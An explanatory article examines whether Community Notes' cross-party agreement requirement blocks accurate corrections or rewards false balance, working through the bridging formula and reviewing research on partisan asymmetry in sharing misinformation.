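# Partisan asymmetry in misinformation and the false-balance risk of requiring cross-party agreement

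## What is the objection to requiring agreement across parties?

Several social media platforms let users write corrections to misleading posts, and publish a correction only when people who usually disagree find it helpful. The best known system is Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter). Its designers wanted corrections that neither political side could use to attack the other. Critics object that the requirement gives each side something close to a veto, and that this does the most damage if one side shares more false claims than the other.

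Suppose that a week before a county election, supporters of Party A share a photograph of a shredding truck and claim that officials are destroying 9,000 ballots cast for their candidate. The photograph is two years old, and the truck was carrying blank surplus ballots. A volunteer writes a correction explaining this and links to the county's disposal record. Forty people rate the correction. Eighteen of the twenty who usually side with Party B call it helpful, but only three of the twenty who usually side with Party A do. A simple majority vote would put the correction under the post, because 21 of the 40 raters found it helpful. A rule requiring approval from both sides would leave the post uncorrected.

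In June 2026, after the Los Angeles mayoral primary, a false claim spread on X that an update of 24,000 ballots had contained no votes for the candidate Spencer Pratt. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) counted fifty proposed corrections. None appeared, because the raters could not agree.

### How Community Notes works

A note is a short, usually sourced text that a contributor proposes to attach to a post. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that joining Community Notes on X requires an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. New contributors can only rate other people's notes, as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. Under the rules Twitter announced in 2022, they earn points when their ratings match a note's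 eventual status, and can write notes once they have five points. Contributors who keep writing notes that end up Not Helpful lose points and can temporarily lose the right to write. X says its staff cannot edit notes.

Nudo and colleagues counted about 1.3 million people who had rated at least one of the 2.2 million notes by December 2025. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a statistical study of the ratings, reports a total of 212.9 million by mid-June 2026.

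A note always has one of three statuses:

- Currently Rated Helpful: enough raters who usually disagree have found the note helpful. X shows it to everyone, under the post. This is a displayed note.
- Currently Rated Not Helpful: such raters agree that the note is unhelpful. Even contributors have to take an extra step to see it.
- Needs More Ratings: every note starts here, and it stays here unless agreement forms one way or the other. This is an undecided note, visible only to contributors.

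The public sees only displayed notes. A note can remain undecided, the third status, because it has too few ratings or because it has plenty of ratings that conflict. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by the team that runs the system, report that a note needs about ten ratings in practice before it can be displayed, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Those notes mostly lack attention. The objection concerns blocked corrections, which are accurate notes that have enough ratings but stay hidden because the camps disagree about them. The invented note about the shredding truck is an example.

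A displayed note can also return to undecided status. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a note that appeared under a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy roughly three hours after its author proposed it. The account behind the post asked its 160,000 or more subscribers on Telegram, a messaging service, to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note was undecided again. The timing is consistent with the request having caused the change, but does not prove it.

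The underlying method, called bridging, scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. The software has no record of anyone's party. A statistical model uses past ratings to infer who tends to disagree with whom, so "supporters of Party A" in the example is shorthand for people with a certain rating history.

Twitter settled on bridging during the pilot of its notes program, which opened in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, with 500 contributors on the first day and a separate website for the notes. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall in *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the designers, that a note at first counted as valid if 84% of its ratings were favorable. Even a threshold this high does not protect a small camp. If 95 of 100 raters belong to one party and 90 of them approve, the note passes even if none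 of the other five do. Notes reached all users in the United States in October 2022 and users worldwide that December. Between those two dates, Birdwatch was renamed Community Notes.

Other companies have since copied the idea. TikTok has a version called Footnotes, and Miller and colleagues also list YouTube as an adopter. In 2025, Meta introduced its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since that change. By September 2026, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page, the company had also begun testing in sixteen Latin American countries. Meta told Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, that it publishes about 240 notes a day. X has allowed AI programs to write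 notes since September 2025, but people still rate them.

### Two claims, and what each one needs

Partisan asymmetry is a difference between political camps in how much false or misleading content they share, though both may share a good deal. *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes uncorrected election posts that the watchdog NewsGuard found on X in October 2026. One presented longer voting hours in a Texas county as fraud in the Democrats' favor. Another, shared by a liberal user, was a doctored picture of a pro-Trump billboard.

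False balance means treating two positions, or two camps, as equally supported or equally at fault when the evidence is unequal.

People who object to requiring agreement tend to conflate two complaints, that it blocks accurate corrections and that it rewards false balance. These are separate problems, since a system might hide many good notes without ever displaying a misleadingly even-handed one.

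The more familiar objection is that requiring agreement blocks notes. CJR argues that programs of this kind fail on divisive topics because they wait for people with different opinions and motives to agree that a post is misleading. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) goes further in its title, which attributes the undermoderation to the system's design. If that is right, recruiting more raters or scoring notes faster would not fix the problem.

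For a single correction to disappear, two things have to be true:

1. Enough raters defend their own side, and mark down a note because of whom it corrects.
2. The rule lets them prevail, so that approval from the other camp cannot make up for their refusal.

Partisan asymmetry is the third premise, and it turns scattered losses into an advantage for one camp. Suppose that Party A's supporters share 300 false posts in a month and Party B's share 100, that every post attracts one accurate note, and that each camp blocks half of the notes against it. Then 150 false posts from Party A's supporters stay uncorrected, and 50 from Party B's. Both camps behaved alike under the same rule, and one of them still kept three times as many falsehoods in circulation. Had they shared equal amounts, the losses would have fallen evenly, and the complaint would only be that the system is too cautious. (Unequal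 stubbornness could also tilt the result, even between camps that share equal amounts.)

These premises are not equally well supported. The designers more or less accept the second. Baxter and colleagues say that no note shows if raters who disagreed in the past cannot agree on it. On the first, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites earlier research in which contributors were more likely to rate a note unhelpful when someone from the other camp had written it. This is a tendency, not a rule. The designers point out that people who disagree about most things often accept a note saying that a video shows a different war. Asymmetry is the hardest premise to establish from the notes. Contributors flag posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, but the same paper leaves open whether this reflects the contributors' choices or the posts.

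For the second claim, suppose another volunteer notices that the first note about the shredding truck has not appeared and writes a softer one: "County officials say the ballots were blank. Critics have questioned how the county handles election materials." Fifteen raters from each camp find it helpful, and it appears. Both sentences may be true, but a reader will still think the matter is open, even though the disposal record settles it.

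False balance also requires raters who defend their own side and a rule that rewards approval from both sides. The evidence must be unequal too, because otherwise an even-handed note would be correct. Raters on the better-supported side must also accept the weaker note, and writers must change their wording to get it through, neither of which the blocking claim requires. If Party B's supporters had rejected the second note as too vague, it would have stayed hidden like the first.

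Writers have a motive to please raters, since their standing depends on how their notes fare, but it is less clear that this pushes them toward vagueness. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (October 2026), DiResta reports that raters often reject notes that go beyond a narrow reply to the specific factual allegation. To raise its output, her program also began writing about health, and it did well on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odor. This is one writer's experience, but it suggests that some of the pressure leads writers to choose safer topics rather than change their wording.

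False balance can also arise between whole camps when one side posts more falsehoods than the other. In the earlier example, Party A's side had 300 false posts and Party B's had 100. If Party A's supporters block 250 of the notes on their side's posts and Party B's supporters block 50, readers see 50 corrections on each side. Anyone who judged the parties by counting displayed notes would conclude that they were equally careless with the truth, though no single note was misleading.

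### The case for requiring agreement

The invented example is unfair to bridging in one respect, because it stipulates that the correction is accurate. The scoring system has only the ratings, 21 favorable and 19 others, split by camp. A misleading note that flattered Party B could receive the same ratings, so any rule that displayed the accurate note because of them would also have to display the misleading one.

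Someone could look at the evidence and decide, but it is difficult to choose who should do so. Before Community Notes, platforms relied on their own staff or on professional media organizations, and Baxter and colleagues say that many people did not want a technology or media company making that judgment. Readers who think a label is biased are unlikely to learn much from it. Meta similarly says that it should not be one of the "arbiters of truth".

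The suspicion is sometimes reasonable. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* notes that partisan asymmetries also appear in what the fact-checking organizations PolitiFact and Snopes choose to check. One side may say more false things, or the fact-checkers may scrutinize one side more, and counting verdicts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Someone who already distrusts the fact-checkers has no reason to accept the first explanation on their word.

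Handing the decision to a majority of raters would not help much. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by a think tank, points out that under a simple majority a partisan bloc could promote notes it likes and suppress notes it dislikes. The raters are hardly a neutral jury either. Nudo and colleagues find that about 20% of them supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active are markedly more polarized than contributors in general. (They think this distorts the outcome under bridging too.)

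The designers also argue that agreement is a sign of accuracy, because in their experience raters with very different views tend to approve the same note only when it is very accurate. They doubt that a correct note does much good if half its readers feel cheated by it, and they worry that such notes would undermine the legitimacy of the whole system, meaning acceptance of the procedure as fair by the people bound by it, including those it rules against. The obvious reply is that a hidden note informs nobody, including undecided readers in either camp.

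How much the objection matters depends partly on what other tools a platform uses against misinformation. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, finds that notes could improve discussion if there are enough of them, they appear quickly, and they are protected against manipulation. But Tech Policy Press reports that the Board also warned that the core design may be structurally unsuited as a platform's main tool against misinformation. Blocking a correction does less harm where a professional fact-check can still appear beside the post, but Meta has removed that option in the United States.

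The dispute now extends to language models, because Miller and colleagues use a version of Grok that its developers trained on what raters had found helpful. Some proposals go further and define a fair answer to a political question as one that people on both sides approve of.

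## How does the scoring rule treat a correction that one side rejects?

A correction that one side rejects usually stays hidden, but the basic formula behind Community Notes does not give either side a literal veto. It gives each note a single score, and strong approval from one side can partly make up for weak approval from the other. In the simplified version worked through below, three more favorable ratings from Party A's side would be enough to display the note about the shredding truck.

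### The formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, set out a model that predicts how a particular person will rate a particular note:

> predicted rating = global baseline + rater leniency + helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

In their notation this is r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ, where u is the rater and n is the note. A Helpful rating counts as 1 and Not Helpful as 0, the only two values the 2022 paper used. X now counts Somewhat Helpful as 0.5, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that such ratings made up only 3.0% of the total.

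- The global baseline reflects how favorable ratings are in general.
- Rater leniency reflects how readily this person approves of notes. Someone who calls nearly everything helpful has a high leniency, so their approval is weak evidence about any one note.
- The viewpoint factors place the rater and the note on a scale that runs through zero. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the model predicts a more favorable rating. If they are on opposite sides, it predicts a less favorable one.
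- The helpfulness score is the approval that the other terms do not explain.

Under the 2022 rule, a note's status depended only on its helpfulness score. Notes scoring 0.40 or more were displayed, those scoring −0.08 or less were marked Not Helpful, and the rest were left undecided.

In the United States, the viewpoint scale inferred from the ratings closely follows the left-right divide. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted the model to 133 million ratings, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also reflected attitudes toward elites and institutions, so the sides there are not simply parties.

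### How the software estimates the terms

The software estimates everything on the right-hand side of the formula from the ratings. It starts with guesses, then repeatedly compares the predicted ratings with the real ones and adjusts all the numbers together to shrink the squared errors. Raters who keep approving of the same notes end up near each other on the viewpoint scale.

Most people rate very few notes. In the pilot data that Wojcik and colleagues used, the median note had four ratings. They dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had made fewer than ten ratings. They also used a single viewpoint scale, because adding a second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073.

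Even then, the same ratings often have more than one explanation. If ten people approve of a note and all ten lean the same way, the note may be helpful, or it may just please that side. Wojcik and colleagues dealt with this by adding penalties for large estimates, so that the software minimizes

> squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

Each penalty keeps an estimate near zero unless the ratings move it away. The penalty on the helpfulness score is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint factors, so the software attributes as much approval as it can to viewpoint, and only the remainder raises the score. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they would rather miss good notes than display bad ones, which they thought could harm the community and the program's reputation.

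### Three notes and two equal camps

To see what this does to a contested correction, suppose that raters fall into two camps of equal size, one at −1 on the viewpoint scale and the other at +1. The baseline is 0.2, everyone is equally lenient, and there are no penalties for now. Let p be a note's average rating in the camp at +1, and q its average rating in the camp at −1. The best fit then satisfies two equations:

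> p = 0.2 + helpfulness score + note's factor
>
> q = 0.2 + helpfulness score − note's factor

The helpfulness score is the mean of the two camps' approval minus 0.2, and the note's viewpoint factor is half the difference in approval between the camps. The first result comes from adding the two camps' equations and the second from subtracting them.

Note A is an accurate correction that both camps accept. Note B is equally accurate, but the camp at −1 resents it. Note C is bland, and both camps mildly approve of it.

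| Note | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Helpfulness score | Note's factor | Result at a threshold of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Displayed |
| B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Undecided |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | Displayed |

Note B has the most enthusiastic supporters of the three, but it is the only one that stays hidden. Note C scores higher because neither side objects to it much. The original note about the shredding truck, with approval of 0.90 and 0.15, would score 0.325 and remain undecided. The softer version, which fifteen of the twenty raters in each camp liked, would score 0.55 and appear.

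### How much approval the other side has to give

The basic formula does not count supporters in each camp, although X suggests such a count when it tells users that a note appears if "enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful". In the example, a note passes when the two camps' approval figures average at least 0.60. Note B would pass if approval in the resentful camp rose from 0.15 to 0.25, even with most of that camp still against it. The note about the shredding truck would need 6 favorable ratings out of 20 from Party A's side instead of 3.

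The formula comes close to a veto when one camp's rejection is nearly total. If every rater in one camp marks a note Not Helpful, the note can score at most 0.30, even if the other camp approves unanimously. Below about 20% approval in one camp, a note cannot reach the threshold of 0.40, however strongly the other camp supports it. The 20% figure depends on that threshold and on the baseline of 0.2.

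In an April 2022 survey by Wojcik and colleagues, nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes that scored well under the method helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The 15,935 respondents were ordinary Twitter users, not Birdwatch contributors, so these percentages cannot be used directly in the formula. Still, they show that notes can do well under bridging without equal support from both parties. In the example, an average rating of 0.80 in one camp and 0.50 in the other would give a score of 0.45.

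The formula also corrects for an unbalanced pool of raters, which a majority vote cannot do. An accurate correction therefore does not score lower merely because the camp it offends has more raters. Suppose 90 of Note B's raters belong to the camp that likes it and 10 to the camp that resents it. Its overall approval is then 87%, enough to pass the 84% threshold that Birdwatch first used. If the numbers were reversed, approval would fall to 23%. The bridging score is still 0.35 in both cases, because the fit depends on how each camp rated the note and not on how many raters each camp has.

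The new method improved on the old rule in practice. In an earlier survey by Wojcik and colleagues, from December 2021, Democrats rated the notes it chose about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the baseline methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

The two camps do not always count equally, however. They do in the example because they are equally far from zero. The helpfulness score is the model's predicted approval from a rater at zero, minus the baseline, so the camp nearer to zero has more influence. If the camp that resents Note B were at −2 instead of −1, the score would rise to 0.48 and the note would appear. If the supportive camp were at +2 instead, the score would drop to 0.22. A camp could therefore have more power to block a note than its opponent without being any more stubborn.

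### What the penalties do to notes with few ratings

The worked example leaves out the penalties, which make it harder for a note rated by only one camp to score well. Suppose the camp at +1 rates a note 0.95 and nobody at −1 has rated it. The ratings are 0.75 above the baseline, and the model has to divide this between the note's helpfulness score and its viewpoint factor. Because the penalty on the score is five times as heavy as the penalty on the factor, the total penalty is smallest when the score gets one sixth, or 0.125, and the factor gets the remaining 0.625. More ratings from the same camp will not bring the score close to 0.40.

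Oddly, the basic formula gives a note a lower score when the other camp doesn't rate it than when the other camp rejects it. With those values, the model predicts an average rating of −0.3 from the other camp, which is lower than any rating can be. Even if everyone there marks the note Not Helpful, their ratings are higher than predicted, and with plenty of ratings on both sides the score rises to about 0.275.

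The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, whichever camp the ratings come from. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the penalty stays the same size regardless of the number of ratings, while the evidence pulling the score away from zero grows with each one. A note with few ratings therefore scores lower than a note with the same average approval and many ratings.

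Suppose the penalty has the same effect as adding one and a half raters who rate exactly at the baseline, a strength invented here to make the effect visible. With ten ratings split evenly between the camps, Note C's score falls from 0.45 to 0.39 and the note stays hidden. With fifty, its score is 0.44 and it appears. Note A would pass with ten ratings because its score is further above the threshold. The penalty mostly delays notes close to the threshold, which are often the ones that one camp only grudgingly accepts.

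Li and Bakker's data suggest that the effect can be large. In their sample of notes on X, 18.0% of those written by people and 13.1% of those written by their AI program were displayed. They then reran the scoring using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post, which left an average of about eight ratings per note. The shares that would qualify for display fell to 1.9% and 2.4%. They attribute the drop to the smaller number of ratings, although the second calculation also covered fewer notes.

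### The gates that X has added

Since 2022, X has added further rules alongside the formula. The most relevant to a split note is a gate called FIRM_REJECT. According to R Street, it flags notes whose early ratings are sharply polarized and prevents them from being displayed. This can happen even when a note has dozens of ratings, most of them favorable. The note stays undecided instead of becoming Not Helpful, so that raters with other views can still supply the missing support. A gate like this could block a note that the formula alone would let through, such as one with approval of 0.95 from one side and 0.25 from the other.

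R Street gives two accounts of what triggers the gate, though. In one, it refers to a sharp split in the ratings. In the other, it says that only raters from one end of the spectrum had reviewed the note, and that the people who disagreed had not necessarily rated it badly. Only the first is a blocked correction, since in the second the other camp has not yet seen the note. Until it is clear which account is right, the number of notes stopped by FIRM_REJECT is not a reliable count of accurate corrections that one side refused.

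Under another rule, X (2025) holds a note to a higher threshold when the "Incorrect" tag is unexpectedly common among raters who the model predicts are unlikely to use it. A strong enough signal can block the note entirely. Predictable complaints from the side a note corrects should therefore count for less than complaints from people who would normally accept it.

The same guide has a rule that marks additional notes Not Helpful. It requires at least three raters on each side of zero, average approval of 0.4 or less on each side, and a mean of 0.3 or less across the two sides. The rule does not apply to Note B, because one camp's average approval was 0.95. Low ratings from one camp can keep a note from being shown to the public, but they are not enough for this rule to mark it Not Helpful.

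Some of the other additions only delay notes. X waits at least 30 minutes before displaying any note that qualifies, and up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. The model's inputs include how raters on each side and in the middle have voted. If the note still qualifies after the wait, X displays it.

X also runs several versions of the formula on different sets of ratings, such as those from countries where the program is well established or those about a single topic, and then reconciles the results. Despite these additions, the helpfulness score still largely determines which notes X rates Helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the scores from data up to March 2025 and tested how well they separated notes that X had rated Helpful from the rest. The result was 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

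### Why blocking costs a rater little

The system also filters out raters it classifies as having poor judgment, which might seem to discourage people from rejecting accurate notes out of loyalty. The 2022 version ran the model once to give every note a provisional status, then compared each rater's early ratings with those statuses. Raters who matched less than 66% of the time were left out of the second and final run. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. X still uses this kind of filter in its main model, but not in its single-topic models, because they have less data.

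But the check in the 2022 version covered only notes with a provisional status of Helpful or Not Helpful. A rater who marked down Note B therefore lost no credit, because Note B stayed undecided. The same rater would have lost credit for marking down Note A, which passed anyway. The filter caught people who opposed a correction only if it passed despite their opposition, not if their side managed to keep it undecided.

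### Accuracy and party totals

No term in the formula measures whether a note is true, and the software does not check the note's sources. A false note with the same ratings as Note A would therefore appear. The "Incorrect" tag is the closest thing to a test of accuracy, but it too records the raters' opinions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the system as relying on "consensus rather than factuality".

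Wojcik and colleagues point out that large groups of people may find a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe. The formula guards against this when only one camp holds the belief, but not when both do.

Their survey results are somewhat reassuring. In April 2022, people who saw a post with a note chosen by the method were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw the post alone, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But this measures whether notes change minds, and a persuasive false note under an accurate post would also reduce agreement with the post. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite other research finding that displayed notes mostly matched the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. This fits the designers' view that agreement between the two sides is a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't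 show how many of the hidden notes are accurate.

The formula also has no term for the post author's party and no target for how many notes each party receives. Reversing the sign of every viewpoint factor, so that left becomes right, would leave every product and every score unchanged. In the earlier example, Party A's supporters wrote 300 false posts and Party B's wrote 100. If each post attracts a note that the two camps rate like Note A, all 400 notes appear, and readers see three times as many corrections under posts by Party A's supporters.

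If every note instead had Note B's ratings, with the corrected camp rejecting each one, none of the 400 would appear. The two parties can still end up with equal totals if one camp blocks far more notes than the other, but the rule is not designed to produce that result.

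## Does one party share more false claims than the other?

In the United States, people on the political right shared more links to unreliable news sites between 2016 and 2022 than people on the left did, and the gap remains when panels balanced between the parties rate the sites. How many more false claims they shared is much less certain, because few researchers have checked the claims themselves. The earlier example's ratio of three false posts from Party A's supporters for every one from Party B's was invented, and the evidence from links cannot confirm it or rule it out.

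To measure partisan asymmetry, someone must decide which claims are false, and the parties disagree about who that should be. Most researchers have relied on professional fact-checkers. A few have relied on ordinary people from both parties, or have read and judged the posts themselves.

### Sites rated by professionals

Most studies collect the links that people share and look up how professionals have rated each site, rather than checking posts one by one. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 1.7 million tweets that current and former members of the US Congress posted between January 2016 and March 2022. NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100, and a score below 60 counts as untrustworthy. Of the links Republicans shared, 3.86% led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.43% for Democrats.

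To check that this did not depend on one company's judgment, they repeated the analysis with a second list they compiled from academic and journalistic fact-checking sources. The table gives the share of links that led to untrustworthy sites.

| Party and list | 2016–2018 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, NewsGuard | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Republicans, second list | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Democrats, NewsGuard | 0.4% | 0.4% |
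| Democrats, second list | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The level differs by a factor of two between the two lists, but on both the Republican share roughly doubled while the Democratic share stayed below 1%.

Politicians aren't typical of the public, so it helps to look at voters too. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 active Twitter accounts to voter registration records. They counted links to about 300 fake news sites, some identified by fact-checkers, journalists and academics and the rest by the researchers themselves. Among people who shared any political content, fewer than 5% of those on the left or in the center ever shared a link to one of these sites, compared with 11% on the right and 21% on the extreme right.

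Even on the extreme right, about four in five of these people shared nothing from the listed sites. About 0.1% of the panel, roughly 16 accounts, produced nearly 80% of the links to fake news, and Grinberg and colleagues excluded the most extreme accounts before comparing left and right. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* reports a similar pattern, with 0.25% of accounts responsible for more than 70% of such content. "Republicans share more fake news" is therefore a poor description of a typical Republican. The objection to requiring agreement is about posts, though, and each false post needs a correction no matter how few people are responsible for them.

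*Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) analyzed aggregated data on 208 million American Facebook users during the 2020 election. Most of the misinformation identified by Meta's fact-checking partners was in a part of the news that only conservatives consumed, and the study found no liberal equivalent. According to an AllSides news summary (2023), 97% of the political news pages that the fact-checkers had rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers. These figures mostly describe what people saw rather than what they shared. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) likewise found a partisan asymmetry in exposure to election rumors and low-quality links during the 2022 midterms.

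### Sites rated by people from both parties

Professional raters of news sites may lean left and may mark down conservative sites partly because of their politics. Lasser and colleagues' second list does not rule out this bias, because people in similar professions produced the ratings behind both lists.

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them. Half had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020 at least once and half had shared #Trump2020. The researchers then looked at the news sites each person had linked to in the month before the election.

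Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news). Groups of ordinary people, balanced between the parties, rated the same sites. With either set of ratings, people who had used the Trump hashtag shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as people who had used the Biden hashtag.

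Partisans on a balanced panel could lower the average ratings of the other side's sites, but this would create a false gap only if Democrats were considerably harsher than Republicans. I would not expect this to account for a fourfold gap, especially when the fact-checkers' ratings produced the same difference. The panel is also the closest thing in this research to the scoring rule of Community Notes, and the asymmetry remained when both parties had equal weight.

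The same association appeared in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023. Rand, a co-author, cautions that the Twitter users in the main sample do not represent Americans in general, and that the finding reflects a particular period.

Mosleh and his co-authors also checked which accounts Twitter had suspended by July 2021. Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the people who used the Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who used the Biden hashtag. The researchers do not rule out bias, but they argue that this difference is not evidence of it, because even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would affect the two groups unequally. Suppose that every low-quality link carries a 1% risk of suspension, whoever posts it. Someone who shares five such links then has about a 5% chance of losing the account, and someone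 who shares twenty has about an 18% chance. The 1% risk is invented for illustration and is not an estimate of how Twitter made its decisions.

### From sites to claims

Unreliable sites publish some true stories and reliable sites publish some false ones, which affects the size of the gap more than its direction. In the NewsGuard figures for 2020–2022, the Republican share of untrustworthy links is nearly fourteen times the Democratic share. If half of the articles on untrustworthy sites and 2% of articles elsewhere were false, about 4.6% of the articles that Republicans linked to would be false, compared with about 2.2% for Democrats. The ratio for false articles would be only about two because most of the links on both sides lead to ordinary news sites.

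Site ratings help predict whether individual articles are accurate. In *When Do Parties Lie?*, a study of members of parliament in 26 countries, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) drew 50 articles from each of five levels of site quality. A coder who did not know the sites' ratings assessed all 250. Most articles from low-rated sites contained misleading or false information, while those from highly rated sites tended to be accurate.

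A bigger difficulty is that most posts contain no link to a news site. Törnberg and Chueri collected 18 million links from politicians' tweets, but 14.7 million led back to Twitter and only 582,148 led to a site with a usable rating. Data of this kind would not include the invented photograph of the shredding truck or the doctored picture of a pro-Trump billboard that NewsGuard found in 2026. Community Notes deals with many posts like these, and counting links cannot show whether the gap between the parties is larger or smaller among them.

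Reading the posts avoids both problems. In *Sentinel node approach to monitoring online COVID-19 misinformation*, four people read 1,151 tweets about COVID-19 and marked those that presented misinformation, using a reference sheet on common false claims. They marked 14.4% of the tweets from a left-leaning cluster of users, 85.1% from a right-leaning cluster and 88.2% from a far-right cluster. Their agreement score was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

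The percentages apply only to the four topics the researchers chose: deaths from COVID-19, masks, the drug hydroxychloroquine, and *Plandemic*, a conspiracy video. False claims on these topics circulated mainly on the right. A reference sheet built around falsehoods popular on the left would probably have narrowed or even reversed the gap. In *Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media*, Freiling, Krause and colleagues (2023) suggest that apparent differences between left and right in research on partisan bias more generally may come from the issues studied.

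They also describe how accepted evidence can change. In spring 2020, fact-checkers relied on published studies to challenge President Trump's claims about hydroxychloroquine. The journals retracted those studies in early June. The retractions gave people who distrusted the fact-checkers a legitimate grievance, even though they did not show that the drug worked.

The best reply to the complaint about chosen topics is that the gap also appears when nobody selects claims in advance, as in the studies that count every link to a rated site. But those studies do not check claims. Community Notes offers another comparison, since its contributors choose the posts. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found 2.3 times as many misleading posts there by Republicans as by Democrats.

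### Outside the United States

The American pattern only partly holds in Germany and Britain. Lasser and colleagues found that conservatives in both countries also linked to untrustworthy sites more often than their main rivals on the left, but still rarely. In Germany the figures were 0.18% for the Christian Democrats and 0.03% for the Social Democrats, and in Britain 0.25% for the Conservatives and 0.05% for Labour. Both conservative parties were below the American Democrats' 0.43%, and the partisan gap did not widen over time in either country. The far-right Alternative for Germany had much higher figures, 8.3% in 2016–2018 and 6.4% in 2020–2022.

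Törnberg and Chueri's larger comparison suggests why. They scored each of 177 parties on the average factual quality of the sites its politicians linked to between 2017 and 2022, then compared parties within the same country. Populist parties on the right had lower scores than populist parties on the left, but among other parties, being further right made no difference. Radical-right parties had the lowest predicted scores of any party family, although the difference from conservative parties was not statistically significant. They think this may be because the boundary between the two families has blurred.

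The pattern was similar in Italy during the pandemic. *Flow of online misinformation during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the share of news from disreputable sources was more than 30 times as large in the Twitter community around the right and center-right parties as in the community with the next-highest share. Verified users in the right and center-right community also averaged about 78 messages each, compared with 15 to 24 in the other party communities.

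In countries like these, the asymmetry may separate one part of the right from everyone else rather than divide the electorate into two camps of similar size. Whether that group could block corrections would depend on how many of its supporters rate notes and where the software places them on the viewpoint scale.

### Equal bias can produce unequal sharing

One side may share more false claims because it sees more of them, rather than because it reasons worse. Grinberg and colleagues found that once people had seen a link from a source that matched their politics, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to share it, whether or not the source was a fake news site. But conservatives had more fake news in their feeds. It made up at least 5% of the political links seen by 16.3% of people on the right, compared with 2.5% of people on the left.

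*Friends as Sensors* (2026) proposes the same mechanism, in which people on both sides share news that suits their party, and most low-quality outlets happen to be on the right. For example, if each side shares 2% of the false claims it sees that suit its party, a side that sees 500 will share ten and a side that sees 100 will share two. But this explanation is incomplete, because people partly choose what they see, and outlets publish what their audiences reward.

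Psychologists have tested bias more directly by giving people on the left and right comparable evidence and changing only which side it favors. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 51 such experiments, Ditto and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives favored information that suited their politics to a similar degree. Baron and Jost replied the same year, in *False Equivalence*, that researchers had not designed those experiments to look for differences between left and right, and had often picked materials likely to hide them. They also questioned whether the experiments measured bias, because someone with good grounds for a belief is right to be more skeptical of evidence against it. Researchers therefore need some standard of accuracy to judge whether unequal treatment of evidence is irrational.

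The disagreement is partly about what "bias" should mean. If it means going easier on evidence for one's own side, the case for rough symmetry is fairly good. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also reports that people on each side rate misinformation as more accurate when it comes from a source on their own side. But bias can also mean ending up further from the truth, and these experiments cannot settle whether the two sides are symmetric in that sense. *Political polarization of trust in science* argues that they are, at least about science, because neither liberals' trust nor conservatives' distrust corresponds to how trustworthy the science is. The argument is theoretical and rests mainly on research on conspiracy theories.

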